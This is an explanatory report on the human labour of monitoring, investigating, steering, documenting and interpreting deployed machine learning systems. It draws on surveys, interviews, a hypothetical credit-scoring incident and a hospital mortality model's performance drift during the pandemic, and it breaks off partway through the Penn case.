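# The human work of monitoring, documenting and interpreting deployed machine learning systems

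## What has to be done after a model is deployed

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose settings come from data. Its developer collects past cases, such as old loans with a record of who repaid, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the function until its outputs fit those cases. The trained model can then take a new case and return a probability, a category, a ranking or, if it is a language model, a passage of text. Hospitals use such models to flag patients whose condition may worsen, banks use them to score credit applications, and public agencies use them to choose which files to inspect. AI agents, which are built on language models, use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

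Software has to fetch the applicant's records, put them into the form the model expects, run the model and deliver the output to a screen or another program. A person or a fixed rule then has to act on that output. A *deployed system* is one or more trained models together with the data feeds, software, people and procedures that put their outputs to use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, makes the same distinction between model and system, and notes that the model is often only a small part of what an organisation runs.

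Before deployment, the developer can test the model on past cases whose outcomes are known. After deployment, somebody has to keep checking that the system still does what it should under current conditions. Software does much of this monitoring, but Naveed and colleagues found that people are still heavily involved in setting up the monitors, investigating what they detect and responding to it. There is also no settled practice for this work. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, drew on three workshops and a literature review and recorded repeated calls for more guidance on how to monitor AI systems in use.

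### How a system fails without an error message

Ordinary software faults tend to be noticeable, as when a page does not load or a program stops and logs an error. Engineers therefore track whether a service is available, how fast it responds and how often it returns errors. A deployed model can pass all these checks while its outputs get worse, which Naveed and colleagues call a *silent failure*. For example, a credit model that returns 0.07 instead of 0.04 has still returned a valid probability. Only repayment could show which figure was more accurate, and that takes years.

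One common cause is *drift*, a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, that can make a model less accurate. A little notation makes the two cases easier to keep apart. Call the inputs x and the outcome y. The training data reflect how often each combination of the two occurred in the past, P(x, y), and that quantity splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

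P(x) is the mix of applicants, and P(y | x) is the chance of default for an applicant of a given kind. The model estimates P(y | x), usually more accurately for kinds of applicant that were common in the training data. If the lender starts advertising to students, P(x) changes, and the model has to score applicants of a kind that was rare in that data. If interest rates rise and households with the same income and debts default more often, P(y | x) changes, and the estimate becomes inaccurate even for familiar kinds of applicant. The lender can see a change in the mix of applicants on the day it happens, because it holds their data, but it can confirm a change in P(y | x) only once it learns whether borrowers have defaulted. Not all drift matters, and it is impossible to tell from the statistics alone whether a given shift harms the lender or its customers.

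Data can also break before they reach the model. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, describes a company that changes its product numbering and keeps both the old and new numbers in the model's inputs to ease the transition. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, which the model still relies on for some products. Correcting an input can also cause problems. A model trained on a badly calibrated signal adjusts to the error, so its outputs jump when the signal's owners fix the calibration without notice.

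People also change their behavior in response to a deployed system. Sculley and colleagues describe a web page on which one system selects products and another selects related reviews. Improving either system changes what visitors click, and therefore the data the other receives, even if the other's code is unchanged. A model can also shape its own future training data. A lender learns about repayment only from people it lent to, so if its model wrongly rejects a group of good borrowers, the lender doesn't collect the data that would reveal the mistake.

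### Five tasks and three roles

*Monitoring* is collecting and checking data from a running system to see whether it still behaves as intended. It often produces an *alert*, a message that a monitored quantity has crossed a set limit. (Hospitals also use "alert" for a different kind of message, a model output that prompts a nurse or doctor to act.) *Investigating* is finding out whether anything is wrong after an alert, a complaint or an odd output and, if so, where in the system the problem began and whom it affected.

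*Steering* means changing how the running system behaves. The people in charge can retrain the model on newer data, roll back to an earlier version, change the score that triggers an action, edit the prompt (the instructions given to a language model), or restrict what the system may be used for. *Documenting* means writing down what the system is for, what data it uses, how well it performed and what has changed since, and keeping that record current so that people who weren't involved can rely on it. *Interpreting* means working out what an output means for the case at hand and what to do about it.

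People in three roles share these tasks. The *developer* is the person or organisation that builds the model or system. The *operator* is the organisation that runs it for its own purposes, including the staff who keep it running. The *decision-maker* is the person who acts on an output or is accountable for the decision, such as a nurse, loan officer or caseworker. The EU's AI Act, which assigns legal duties by role, calls the developer a "provider" and the operator a "deployer". A bank that builds its own credit model is both developer and operator, while a clinic that buys a model is only an operator.

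Some of these tasks involve more than one role. Choosing an alert threshold, for example, is only partly a technical matter, because it depends on how much harm a missed fault would do and how many false alarms the staff can handle. Naveed and colleagues list data scientists, software engineers, operations engineers, domain experts, system owners and managers among those who have to agree on such choices.

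### One loan application

A hypothetical lender buys a credit model from a software company. The model estimates each applicant's probability of defaulting within two years. The lender automatically approves applications at 5% or below and declines those above 12%. It sends the rest to a loan officer.

A woman applies for an £8,000 loan on a Monday. The lender's system pulls her credit record and gets her monthly income from a payroll data service. Over the weekend, that service changed its income field from pay before tax to take-home pay and announced the change in a release note that nobody at the lender read. Her income therefore arrives as £2,400 instead of £3,000. Both are ordinary incomes, so no check fails. The model returns a risk of 7% instead of 4%, and her application goes to a loan officer instead of straight to approval.

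The loan officer makes the decision, so she has to interpret the 7%. She looks at the payslip in the file, sees £3,000, approves the loan and sends the operations team a note about the mismatch. She catches it partly by luck. Another applicant's score rises from 9% to 14% for the same reason, and the system automatically refuses that application without anyone looking at it.

Meanwhile the operations team monitors the share of applications that go to loan officers. It is normally about 20%, and the team has set an alert at 28%. On Wednesday the share reaches 31% and the alert fires. The system could still be working properly, because a new advertising campaign might have drawn in riskier applicants. An analyst plots median income by day and finds that it fell by a fifth overnight. The loan officer's note offers a likely explanation. The analyst rings the payroll service, which confirms the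 change, and then the software company, which confirms that it trained the model on pay before tax. The analyst needed all three sources because no one person had the payslip, the lender's logs and the training record.

Steering comes next. Retraining the model on take-home pay would be a lasting repair, but it needs historical data in the new form and a fresh round of testing. The lender instead suspends automatic refusals that afternoon, gets the old field back the next day, rescores every application since Saturday and reopens the wrongful refusals. Someone then documents the incident, the dates and the applications affected, and adds to the description of the data feed that income means pay before tax. If that definition had been there earlier, and someone had been responsible for checking release notes against it, the lender might have caught the change before Monday.

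### Interpreting an output and explaining a model

The loan officer asked what she should do with a score of 7%. She could also have asked why the model gave that score, and different people tend to need the answers to these two questions. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report, draws on experimental psychology to distinguish interpretation from explanation. Interpretation relates an output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals, values and preferences. Explanation accurately describes the mechanism that produced the output. Broniatowski argues that explanation is more useful to model developers and data scientists, while interpretation matters to users and regulators. The terms are not standard, and many researchers use "interpretability" for the study of what goes on inside a model, which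 would count as explanation under Broniatowski's definitions.

A *model explanation* is an account of why a model gave an output or how the model works internally. It comes from a method designed to explain models or from a model simple enough for people to read. If the lender's software had given low income as the main reason for the 7%, it would have described the model correctly, but the income figure would still have been wrong. The explanation might have helped the loan officer find the right field sooner. It could not have shown her that the field held take-home pay, or whether the lender's policy allowed her to approve the loan anyway.

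People also interpret model outputs that come without explanations. *Accounts, Accountability and Agency for Safe and Ethical AI* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2020) returns to an earlier study of radiologists in the UK breast screening programme who used a prototype tool that marked suspicious areas on mammograms without giving reasons. One radiologist dismissed a whole row of marks as lying on "innocent things". A reader judged another mark to be an artefact, a flaw in the image, having often seen the tool mark the edge of the film. The radiologists were building their own theory of the tool from watching it, which Procter and colleagues describe as "repairing" what the machine shows. These improvised accounts were sometimes useful but could be unreliable and misleading, which Procter and colleagues see as a reason to want better explanations. Their example rests on observation and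 a few quoted remarks, so it shows that the radiologists interpreted unexplained marks but not how accurate their interpretations were.

### Technical debt and invisible work

Two older bodies of thought bear on why organisations underestimate this labour, one from software engineering and one from sociology.

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of *technical debt* in 1992 to describe how shortcuts that let a team move quickly create extra work later, much as a loan accrues interest. Sculley and colleagues applied it to machine learning, arguing that models are relatively fast and cheap to develop and deploy but difficult and expensive to maintain. They attributed this difficulty to the entanglement of a model's inputs. When one input changes, the weight of all the others may change too, which they call the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle. An engineer therefore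 cannot repair one part and assume that the rest will behave as before.

Much of the technical debt is outside the model. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" suggests that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data in and out of general-purpose packages. The configuration settings also reflect the system's particular history. In one of the paper's examples, an input was logged incorrectly from 14 to 17 September, and somebody has to remember this whenever the team retrains on data from that period. Thresholds set by hand may stop being valid once the model updates.

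The 5% figure is illustrative. Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience at Google, reported no hours or costs, and conceded that the technical debt metaphor provides no strict metric. They did not ask for more staff. They saw frequent processes with many manual steps as a warning sign, called it brittle to rely on people to answer urgent alerts, and recommended automated responses where possible. Judging by Naveed and colleagues' review eleven years later, automation is now widely used to monitor systems and report problems, but responding to those problems still relies on people.

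The sociological idea is older and is not specific to software. In *The Articulation of Project Work*, Strauss (1988) used the term *articulation work* for the specifics of fitting tasks and sequences of tasks together so that work flows. Some people do this explicitly because coordination is their assigned job, while others do it implicitly. Strauss gives the example of secretaries on research projects, whom colleagues consider invaluable but who mostly go unrecognized. Bowker and Star, in *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work*, emphasize that articulation work gets things back on track when events depart from the plan, as when a host forgets to order a projector and someone has to put together a handout. They find a great deal of it among head nurses and air traffic controllers. The loan officer's note and the analyst's telephone calls are also articulation work, and a diagram of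 the lender's system would not include them.

*Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) argues that no work is inherently visible or invisible, and that people see it through indicators such as a finished object or a changed state of affairs. The paper is not about deployed models, but its argument carries over fairly well. A new model is a finished object with an accuracy figure attached. If an analyst catches a changed data feed before it reaches any customer, the month looks to outsiders as if nothing happened. Strauss also limited his theory to projects, which end. A deployed system may have no planned end, so an organisation that funds its model as a project may well close the budget at about the time the upkeep begins.

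Documentation has the best evidence of the five tasks, though that evidence comes from open-source software rather than deployed models. *The Types, Roles, and Practices of Documentation in Data Analytics* (Geiger, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2018) draws on fieldwork and interviews with 11 contributors to open-source software for data analysis. Most did not report enjoying writing documentation as much as writing code, and their motivation depended partly on how much credit they expected for it. The paper also cites a 2017 survey of open-source contributors in which 93% called incomplete or outdated documentation a pervasive problem and 60% said they rarely or never contributed to documentation. These were largely volunteer projects, so the percentages do not transfer to organizations such as banks, which can order their staff to keep records, but the weak incentive to document may still apply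 there.

An organisation should not necessarily make all of this work visible. Nardi and Engeström argue in *A Web on the Wind* that visibility is neither good nor bad in itself, and that both revealing and concealing work can have drawbacks. If the lender starts to log every payslip check, it can use the log to hire enough loan officers, but also to set a target of ninety seconds per check.

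## How monitors are set up and what they demand of people

The lender in the loan example learned of its data fault from one monitor, a limit on the share of applications sent to loan officers. Someone had earlier chosen that measure, had the system record it daily, set the limit at 28% and decided which team would get the alert. The alert fired on Wednesday, days after the payroll service changed the income field. A monitor on median income could have fired sooner, but nobody had set one up.

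In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages. In the *define* stage, people choose what to track and what counts as abnormal. The next three stages are *observe* (collect the data), *detect* (compare the data with the limits) and *notify* (tell someone). The last two are *analyse* (find the cause) and *respond* (change the system). Software does most of the detecting and sends the alerts, while people do most of the defining and analysing, with some help from tools.

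This picture comes from documents, not from observing people at work. Naveed and colleagues started from 7,186 search results and ended with 94 sources: 37 academic papers and 57 items of grey literature (material from outside academic journals and conferences). Of those 57, 39 are websites for monitoring tools and 16 are preprints, so the finding that alerting is "fully automated" rests partly on vendors' descriptions of their own products. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report an evaluation in live production. Only two of the 24 are user studies with practitioners. The sources therefore give good reason to believe that software can run the checks, but much less reason to believe that the checks find the faults that matter or save anyone time.

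### Choosing what to watch and recording it

To set up a monitor, someone first has to choose metrics. They also have to write a *schema* (a list of rules the data must satisfy), choose a *baseline* (the period or dataset that counts as normal) and set thresholds. Naveed and colleagues found that people mostly choose metrics and write schemas by hand, while tools often give partial help with baselines and thresholds.

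The lender's schema might require monthly income to be a number between £0 and £50,000, but take-home pay would pass that check too. The lender needed a rule that the field match the gross figure on the payslip, and only someone who knew how payroll data can go wrong would think of it. Software could not check that rule from the income field alone, so a person would have to compare a few payslips with the field each week or find a second data source.

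The choice of baseline also affects which changes trigger an alert. If the lender compares each month with the one before, a rise of one percentage point a month in referrals to loan officers never looks unusual, although it adds up to 12 points in a year. Comparing each month with the training data will catch the slow rise, but if the lender then deliberately moves into student lending, the alert will keep firing until someone approves a new baseline. Software can calculate a threshold from last year's figures, but somebody has to judge whether last year was acceptable. Naveed and colleagues recommend testing a proposed threshold on a later stretch of data and having system owners and domain experts approve it. Nineteen of their sources describe trade-offs of this kind as a problem, and nine report that there are no accepted standards to follow.

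Before the observe stage can run unattended, engineers have to add code that logs each input, each output, the model version and the time. They also have to decide how long to keep the records and who may read them, which is harder for a language model because its logs contain whatever users typed. Small omissions in the logs can make later checks impossible. If the lender stores scores without application numbers, for example, it cannot match them to repayments two years later, and it will never know how accurate the model was.

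Most monitoring focuses on the model and its data. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, an agent's steps, the servers, and the application in which people use the output. None of their sources covers monitoring of all five, and eight cover four. This count slightly understates coverage, since only systems built on generative AI have an agent layer. The application gets less attention than the model or its data, even though it is where a wrongly refused customer would show up.

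### Measuring a shift in the data

Some detection is simple, such as checking that a field isn't empty. Drift is harder to detect, because software has to compare two distributions. In credit scoring the usual measure is the *population stability index* (PSI). An analyst divides an input into groups, such as income bands. Let q be a group's share of cases in the baseline and p its share now. The index adds up one term for each group:

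PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q)

If nothing changes, every term is zero. A group that grows or shrinks adds a positive amount, because the difference and the logarithm have the same sign.

Suppose half of the lender's applicants used to earn above £2,500 a month and half below, and the split is now 60/40. The group that grew contributes 0.10 × ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.018. The group that shrank contributes −0.10 × ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.022. The PSI is the sum of the two, about 0.04.

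This is nothing to worry about by the usual rule of thumb. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the cut-offs. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, one between 0.1 and 0.25 means a small change, and one above 0.25 means a substantial change. Two groups that start out equal would have to shift to about 66/34 to cross the lower cut-off and about 74/26 to cross the upper one.

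The meaning of these cut-offs depends on the amount of data. The paper discusses work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, who showed that the value PSI can reach by chance falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of groups. Suppose a lender compares each week's applications with a very large baseline, using ten equal income bands. If nothing has changed, the PSI for 100 applications will still exceed 0.1 roughly one week in three. With 10,000 applications, chance alone would push it above 0.002 less than 5% of the time. A small lender that adopts the standard limits will therefore react to random variation, while a large one may ignore real changes.

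A significance test at the 1% level raises an alarm only if chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one less than 1% of the time. With enough data, almost any difference, however small, raises an alarm. If 50% of 100,000 applicants used a phone last month and 51% of 100,000 did this month, the test raises an alarm because chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 100,000 times. The PSI for the same change is only 0.0004.

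The lender can't tell from either figure whether the model has become less accurate. Suppose the model is right for 92% of phone applicants and 88% of the others. If the share of phone applicants grows from 50% to 60%, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 90.4%. Comparing inputs also misses the other kind of drift, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Naveed and colleagues found many sources on monitoring drift in inputs or outputs, but only two on monitoring that relation.

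### The cost of false alarms

Notification seems like the easiest stage to automate because software sends the message. Someone still has to decide who receives it and how urgent it is, and people have to open a dashboard to see what it shows. Most of the human work comes after the message arrives.

Suppose an operator tests 200 inputs every day at the 1% level. Even if nothing ever changes, it can expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to dismiss each one, this takes about 243 hours a year. If the operator tests each input separately in five regions, it runs 1,000 tests a day and can expect ten false alarms a day.

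A stricter limit reduces the workload but makes real shifts harder to detect. The operator could divide the 1% by 200 and test each input at the 0.005% level, which would bring false alarms down to about one every 100 days across all the inputs. Keeping the same chance of catching a real shift of a given size would then take about twice as many cases. The operator of a daily monitor would have to either wait longer to collect them or accept that moderate shifts will go unnoticed.

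Real faults also produce too many alerts. The change to the payroll field could have set off separate alerts for income, debt-to-income ratio, average score and share of referrals, and an analyst would have had to work out that all four had one cause. Naveed and colleagues list repeated false alarms and the merging of related alerts as open problems. Fifteen of their sources report trouble with thresholds and alert quality.

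### What practitioners say about the work

*A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) recorded earlier complaints about this burden in interviews with 13 practitioners who deployed models or dealt with customers who did. One imagined being woken at midnight by a drift alert and said, "if there is no drift, I am going to be mad." Another described an app whose use peaked every weekend and asked how a monitor would distinguish that pattern from real drift. The interviewees wanted a monitor to suggest what to do and leave the decision to them, rather than start retraining a model by itself.

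They also doubted that one product could suit everyone. All 13 described difficulty adapting monitoring to their own field, and some worried about sending private data to an outside monitoring service. They treated checks on data and drift as basic or intermediate needs, and fairness checks as an extra driven by regulation. Two of the three researchers worked for Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, and some interviewees built monitoring tools themselves. These ties are a reason for caution about their call for fully managed monitoring services, but less so about the complaints, which don't make the products look good.

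*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a larger group, a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Of these, 77% said they monitored their systems in production. Across the whole sample, 47% mainly used automated methods, 19% monitored by hand, 9% relied on user feedback and 2% combined these approaches. More experienced practitioners were no more likely to automate. Some of those who monitored by hand said automated tools were too complex or did not suit their systems.

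Only 34% of the participants, about 31 people, answered the open question about challenges. The largest theme in their answers, at 40%, was the extra work and cost of monitoring, including alert fatigue and the time spent learning tools. Set-up and configuration accounted for 31%, and connecting monitors to existing systems for 21%. When all participants could choose improvements from a list, automatic set-up of monitors ranked first. Recommended fixes and fully automatic fixes drew almost equal support, so the earlier interviewees' reluctance to let software act alone may not be universal.

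Even with monitoring, about 40% of participants said that detecting, diagnosing and fixing a problem took at least three days, and sometimes more than a week.

The 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues probably overstates how common monitoring is. Participants were recruited through social media, direct messages and a paid survey site, and they described their own practice. Naveed and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues, which found that most models in production had no monitoring. Oddly, problems with data quality and missing outcomes made up only 8% of the challenges in the 2025 survey, possibly because many participants monitored response times and computing resources, which can be measured without outcomes. Anyone checking whether a model is still right soon has to deal with missing outcomes.

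### Late and missing outcomes

A *label* is a recorded outcome or an expert's judgement used to check a model's output. The labels are already in the data during development, but after deployment they may arrive late, as with the lender's two-year defaults, or not at all, as with the applicants it refused. After six months the lender has labels only for the borrowers who defaulted quickly, and if it counts everyone else as having repaid, the loans will look safer than they are.

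Acting on a model's output can also remove the evidence of whether it was correct. Suppose a hospital model warns that a patient will deteriorate, a nurse intervenes and the patient recovers. The record shows a warning and no deterioration, as it would after a false alarm, so the model will seem less accurate the better staff respond to its warnings.

Operators often fall back on a proxy that is available sooner. The lender, for example, could count missed payments in the first three months. This helps if early missed payments track later defaults, and somebody has to check periodically that they still do. Naveed and colleagues recommend reviewing a sample of cases once their real outcomes are known, including cases the monitor did not flag, because otherwise nobody learns what the proxy misses.

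The alternative is to pay experts for labels. A radiologist can look again at a scan and say whether the model read it correctly. How many scans does that take? Suppose a model was 90% accurate before deployment and the hospital wants to know if accuracy has fallen to 87%. It uses a two-sided test at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance (the test's *power*) of detecting such a fall. If the 90% figure is reliable enough to treat as fixed, a standard formula gives the number of cases:

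n = [1.96 · √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 · √(0.87 × 0.13)]² / (0.90 − 0.87)² ≈ 840

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. At three minutes a case, 840 cases take about 42 hours of expert time. The formula divides by the square of the fall, so detecting a smaller fall requires many more cases.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labelled cases needed | Hours at three minutes a case |
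|---|---|---|
| 85% | about 320 | about 16 |
| 87% | about 840 | about 42 |
| 89% | about 7,200 | about 360 |

A radiologist who labels 20 scans in one hour each week would need 42 weeks to reach 840. By then, the model might have been missing cancers for most of a year. Those 840 labels also measure only average performance across sites. A hospital group that wants the same assurance for each of five sites needs about 4,200 labels.

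### Statistical tests for clinical models

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals now check their predictive models by hand, irregularly and often after something has gone wrong. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US medical regulator, included a plan for surveillance after deployment. That review studied gaps in reporting, so some of the other 91% may have had unreported plans. Dolin and colleagues want monitors with stated error rates, so that a hospital knows in advance how often a test will raise a false alarm or miss a real decline in performance.

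Their scheme uses one group of tests to check whether the data have changed since deployment. If they have, another test checks whether performance has fallen by more than the hospital will tolerate. This test assumes that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, where M₀ is the model's performance before deployment, M₁ is its performance now and τ is the largest acceptable drop. It raises an alarm only if the labelled cases give strong evidence against that assumption. Clinicians have to choose τ because it depends on how much worse the model can get before patients are at risk. This answers the complaint that statistically significant shifts may not matter, since a change in patients' ages, for example, triggers no repair unless performance has fallen too far.

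The tolerance makes the test more useful but requires many more labels. For the model whose accuracy has fallen from 90% to 87%, a one-sided 5% test for any fall needs about 670 labels for 80% power. If the hospital tolerates a drop of two points, it has to show that accuracy is below 88% when it is really 87%. Detecting that one-point gap takes about 6,700 labels, or 334 hours at three minutes each. Few hospitals could spare the time for this as a routine check, which explains why Dolin and colleagues insist that the tests be *label-efficient* as well as statistically valid, and list the scarcity of labels as an open problem.

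Dolin and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the amount of labelling that monitoring requires. Tests on the inputs need no labels, so a hospital can run them all the time. It can also use surrogate labels, such as billing codes, laboratory results, or readmission within 30 days where the outcome of interest is readmission within 90, though they acknowledge that surrogates can be noisy and can themselves degrade. A third option is to have experts label the most informative cases first. However, an expert who looks only at cases that are difficult for the model will see a higher proportion of errors than in a random sample, so the resulting percentage will not estimate overall accuracy. Dolin and colleagues point to testing methods by Li and others that select cases in this way and keep the error rates valid.

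Dolin and colleagues also propose a test for declines that averages hide. If a fifth of patients are over 75, and accuracy falls from 90% to 82% for them but rises from 90% to 92% for everyone else, overall accuracy stays at 90%. The proposed test would mark each prediction as correct or incorrect and check whether the pattern of correct predictions across patients has changed. For hospitals that run many monitors at once, they recommend methods that control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. This would limit the burden of false alarms from 200 daily tests without making each test as strict as dividing the significance threshold by 200 would.

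Any scheme that checks the inputs first misses a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, as when a new treatment saves more patients of the same kind. Dolin and colleagues' own test for this kind of drift requires labels, so a hospital has to label some cases routinely, even in months when the inputs look stable.

Dolin and colleagues compare their approach with three others. A model that keeps learning from new cases can adapt quickly, but it needs frequent labels, and its constant changes make it hard for a regulator to know which version it is examining. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change occurred but not where in the data, and it depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Conformal prediction attaches a set of plausible answers to each output. Growth in these sets can signal a problem, but often after performance has dropped. Dolin and colleagues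 also object that conformal prediction assumes the order of the cases carries no information, which is doubtful in a hospital, where patients share wards, scanners and doctors. They acknowledge a similar limitation in their own tests, which treat the cases within each period as independent.

The case for setting error rates in advance is strong, because without them a hospital cannot tell whether a monitor that raises no alarms is missing problems. The case that hospitals can run such tests depends on methods for reducing the number of labels needed, which are still under development. The proposal by Dolin and colleagues covers only predictive models. It leaves out language models, whose outputs vary from one run to the next and are harder to mark as right or wrong.

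### When another model does the grading

A support chatbot may have many acceptable ways of answering the same question. Ordinary monitors can track its response time, cost and answer length, but someone has to read an answer to know if it is correct. Participants in the 2025 survey said they often monitored generative AI by hand because they could not find suitable tools. Monitoring by hand is not possible with thousands of answers a day, so many operators use a second language model as a grader. It receives the question, the answer and a set of written criteria, sometimes with the source documents, and returns a score or verdict. This is among the most prominent detection methods for generative AI in the 2026 review.

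People still have to write the criteria and check whether the grader applies them as an expert would. Naveed and colleagues treat the grader's scores as proxies for human judgement and describe the evidence for their reliability as weak. Of the 50 sources in their review that cover generative AI, 46 are grey literature and 33 are tool websites.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 200 are bad. The grader flags 90% of the bad answers and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones. It flags 180 bad answers and 490 good ones, 670 in all. The dashboard shows a failure rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%, and only about a quarter of the flagged answers are bad. A team that reads every flagged answer, at two minutes each, will spend about 22 hours a day reading.

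An operator can check the grader by having people grade a sample of the same answers. The operator has to measure separately how often the grader flags good answers and how often it passes bad ones, as Naveed and colleagues recommend, because overall agreement can be high even if the grader catches no bad answers. In this example, the grader agrees with people on 95% of answers, but a grader that passed everything would agree on 98%, because 98% of the answers are fine.

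Measuring how many bad answers the grader misses is the slow part. The grader has passed 9,330 answers, and 20 of them are bad. A reviewer who reads 500 of the passed answers at random will spend almost 17 hours and find about one bad one. Naveed and colleagues suggest concentrating on uncertain cases and those where two monitors disagree. They also recommend testing monitors on past incidents or deliberately introduced faults. The operator could add known bad answers to the stream and count how many the grader catches, though this only tests for the kinds of mistake that someone has thought of.

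The comparison with human graders may no longer hold after a vendor updates the model behind the grader or the chatbot's owner edits its prompt, so people have to repeat at least part of it. With AI agents, people have to grade the steps as well as the final answer, because an agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action or a long series of pointless steps. Naveed and colleagues list automatically detecting violations across those steps as an open problem.

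## Investigating problems and changing a running system

Once an alert or a complaint comes in, someone has to decide whether it matters, find the cause, choose a repair and check that the repair worked. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes this work through interviews, held in 2021 and 2022, with 18 machine learning engineers at companies working on chatbots, self-driving cars, banking, advertising and other applications. The researchers found that deployment and upkeep were harder to automate than the earlier work of exploring data and building models, though they had expected them to be easier.

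The engineers worked in a loop of four stages. They prepared data, experimented with changes, evaluated and deployed the promising ones, then monitored the result and responded to faults, which often meant returning to the data. Software ran many routine steps, such as fetching new data each day and retraining the model on it. The study's eighteen interviews can show that a practice exists but not how common it is, and the researchers found their first participants through their own professional contacts.

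### Deciding what needs attention

Six of the engineers described on-call rotations. For a week or two, one engineer takes main responsibility for a model and opens a ticket for each fault or complaint. At the end of the shift, the engineer writes up the major problems and how the team fixed them. Ten described a shared queue that often held more faults than the team could clear, so they tagged tickets by priority. One engineer admitted to ignoring most alerts and estimated that 90% of them needed no immediate action.

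Sorting problems by urgency, or *triage*, depends partly on knowing which alerts recur harmlessly, which engineers learn by being on call. It also depends on knowing how much harm a wrong output would do, which a manager or domain expert is more likely to know. At the lender in the loan example, an alert about slow scoring could wait until morning, but one about automatic refusals had to be handled sooner because rejected applicants may borrow elsewhere at a worse rate.

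Much of the knowledge about which alerts are harmless is not written down. One interviewee said that new colleagues "freak out in the first 2 rotations", so the team has them shadow someone until they recognise the patterns. Five engineers said that when someone with this knowledge leaves, nobody can tell why a check has the limits it has. One company was building a model to hide types of alert that engineers had rarely acted on. This would reduce the number of alerts engineers see, but if they had been wrong to ignore a type of alert, the model would keep hiding it.

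Four of the engineers worked with *service-level objectives*, which are minimum standards such as 95% accuracy for a model that sorts images. If performance drops below the standard, the system counts as broken and nobody has to argue about whether to act. But a team can apply an accuracy standard only if it has recent labels.

### Separating a data fault from a real change

The investigator next has to work out whether the data went wrong or the world changed. If a feed is broken, the team can repair it. Retraining the model on the broken data would make it perform worse once the feed recovered. If borrowers really have become riskier, the data is correct and the team has no feed to repair.

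Data faults often start suddenly, affect every record from one source and conflict with a second source. Real changes are more likely to show up in several independent sources and to have an explanation outside the system. These clues can mislead, since a real change such as a lockdown can also start suddenly, and a data fault such as a degrading sensor can develop slowly. Six of Shankar and colleagues' interviewees narrowed the search by splitting the data by customer or type of case. The lender's analyst could have split applicants by payroll provider and found that incomes had fallen only for those whose data came through one service. Feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output, can also identify a suspicious input, but it can't explain why the input changed.

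Suppose the lender's refusals rise from 10% to 16% in a week when the team releases a new model and the data also change. To separate the two effects, the analyst can run the old model on this week's applications and the new model on last week's. If the old model refuses 15% of this week's applicants and the new one refuses 11% of last week's, the change in the data accounts for most of the rise. This test takes an hour or two, but it is possible only if the lender has kept the old model and the old inputs.

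The causes vary widely. Shankar and colleagues' interviewees had seen a language model go wrong because someone forgot to drop apostrophes, and an input with half its values missing for a "long time". A few faults recurred across companies, such as swapped labels and *data leakage*, in which the training data include information that will not exist when the model has to make its prediction. For example, a lender would cause leakage by training on a field that staff fill in only after granting a loan. Four interviewees mentioned a useful symptom, a large drop from test accuracy to live accuracy immediately after release. The world has had little time to change by then, so the more likely cause is a mismatch between test and live data, or an error in the code.

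Finding the cause of a problem usually takes knowledge from more than one team. Data engineers know how the feeds work, machine learning engineers know how the model uses them, and domain experts know what the values mean. In *AI and Clinical Decision Support*, a talk to hospital doctors, Parikh (2023) described a tool that flags cancer patients at high risk of death. Blood cancer specialists complained that it flagged too many of the wrong patients. Their patients often come into hospital for planned stem cell transplants, and the model had treated those admissions as signs of illness. The admission records were correct, so a data quality check would not have found the problem.

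### The Penn mortality model during the pandemic

The tool, which belongs to the University of Pennsylvania's health system, estimates the risk that a cancer outpatient will die within 180 days, using demographic details, diagnoses and laboratory results from the previous six months. Since January 2019, Penn has used the scores to prompt clinicians to talk with patients whose risk is 10% or higher about their goals and end-of-life wishes.

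*Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) analysed 237,336 appointments at 18 clinics. It compared the 14 months before the pandemic with June to December 2020, treating March to May 2020 as a transition. The share of appointments that the model marked as high-risk fell from 35.0% to 28.2%. This 6.8-point drop is probably the source of a widely repeated claim, which appears in Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, that the model became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. The drop is in the share of appointments flagged, not in the model's accuracy.

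The drop in detection was larger. Before the pandemic, the model flagged 58.8% of the patients who died within 180 days. In the later period it flagged 42.3%, a fall of 16.5 percentage points, or 28% of the earlier rate. Navathe and Parikh round the 28% to 30% in *How the Pandemic Made Algorithms Go Haywire*.

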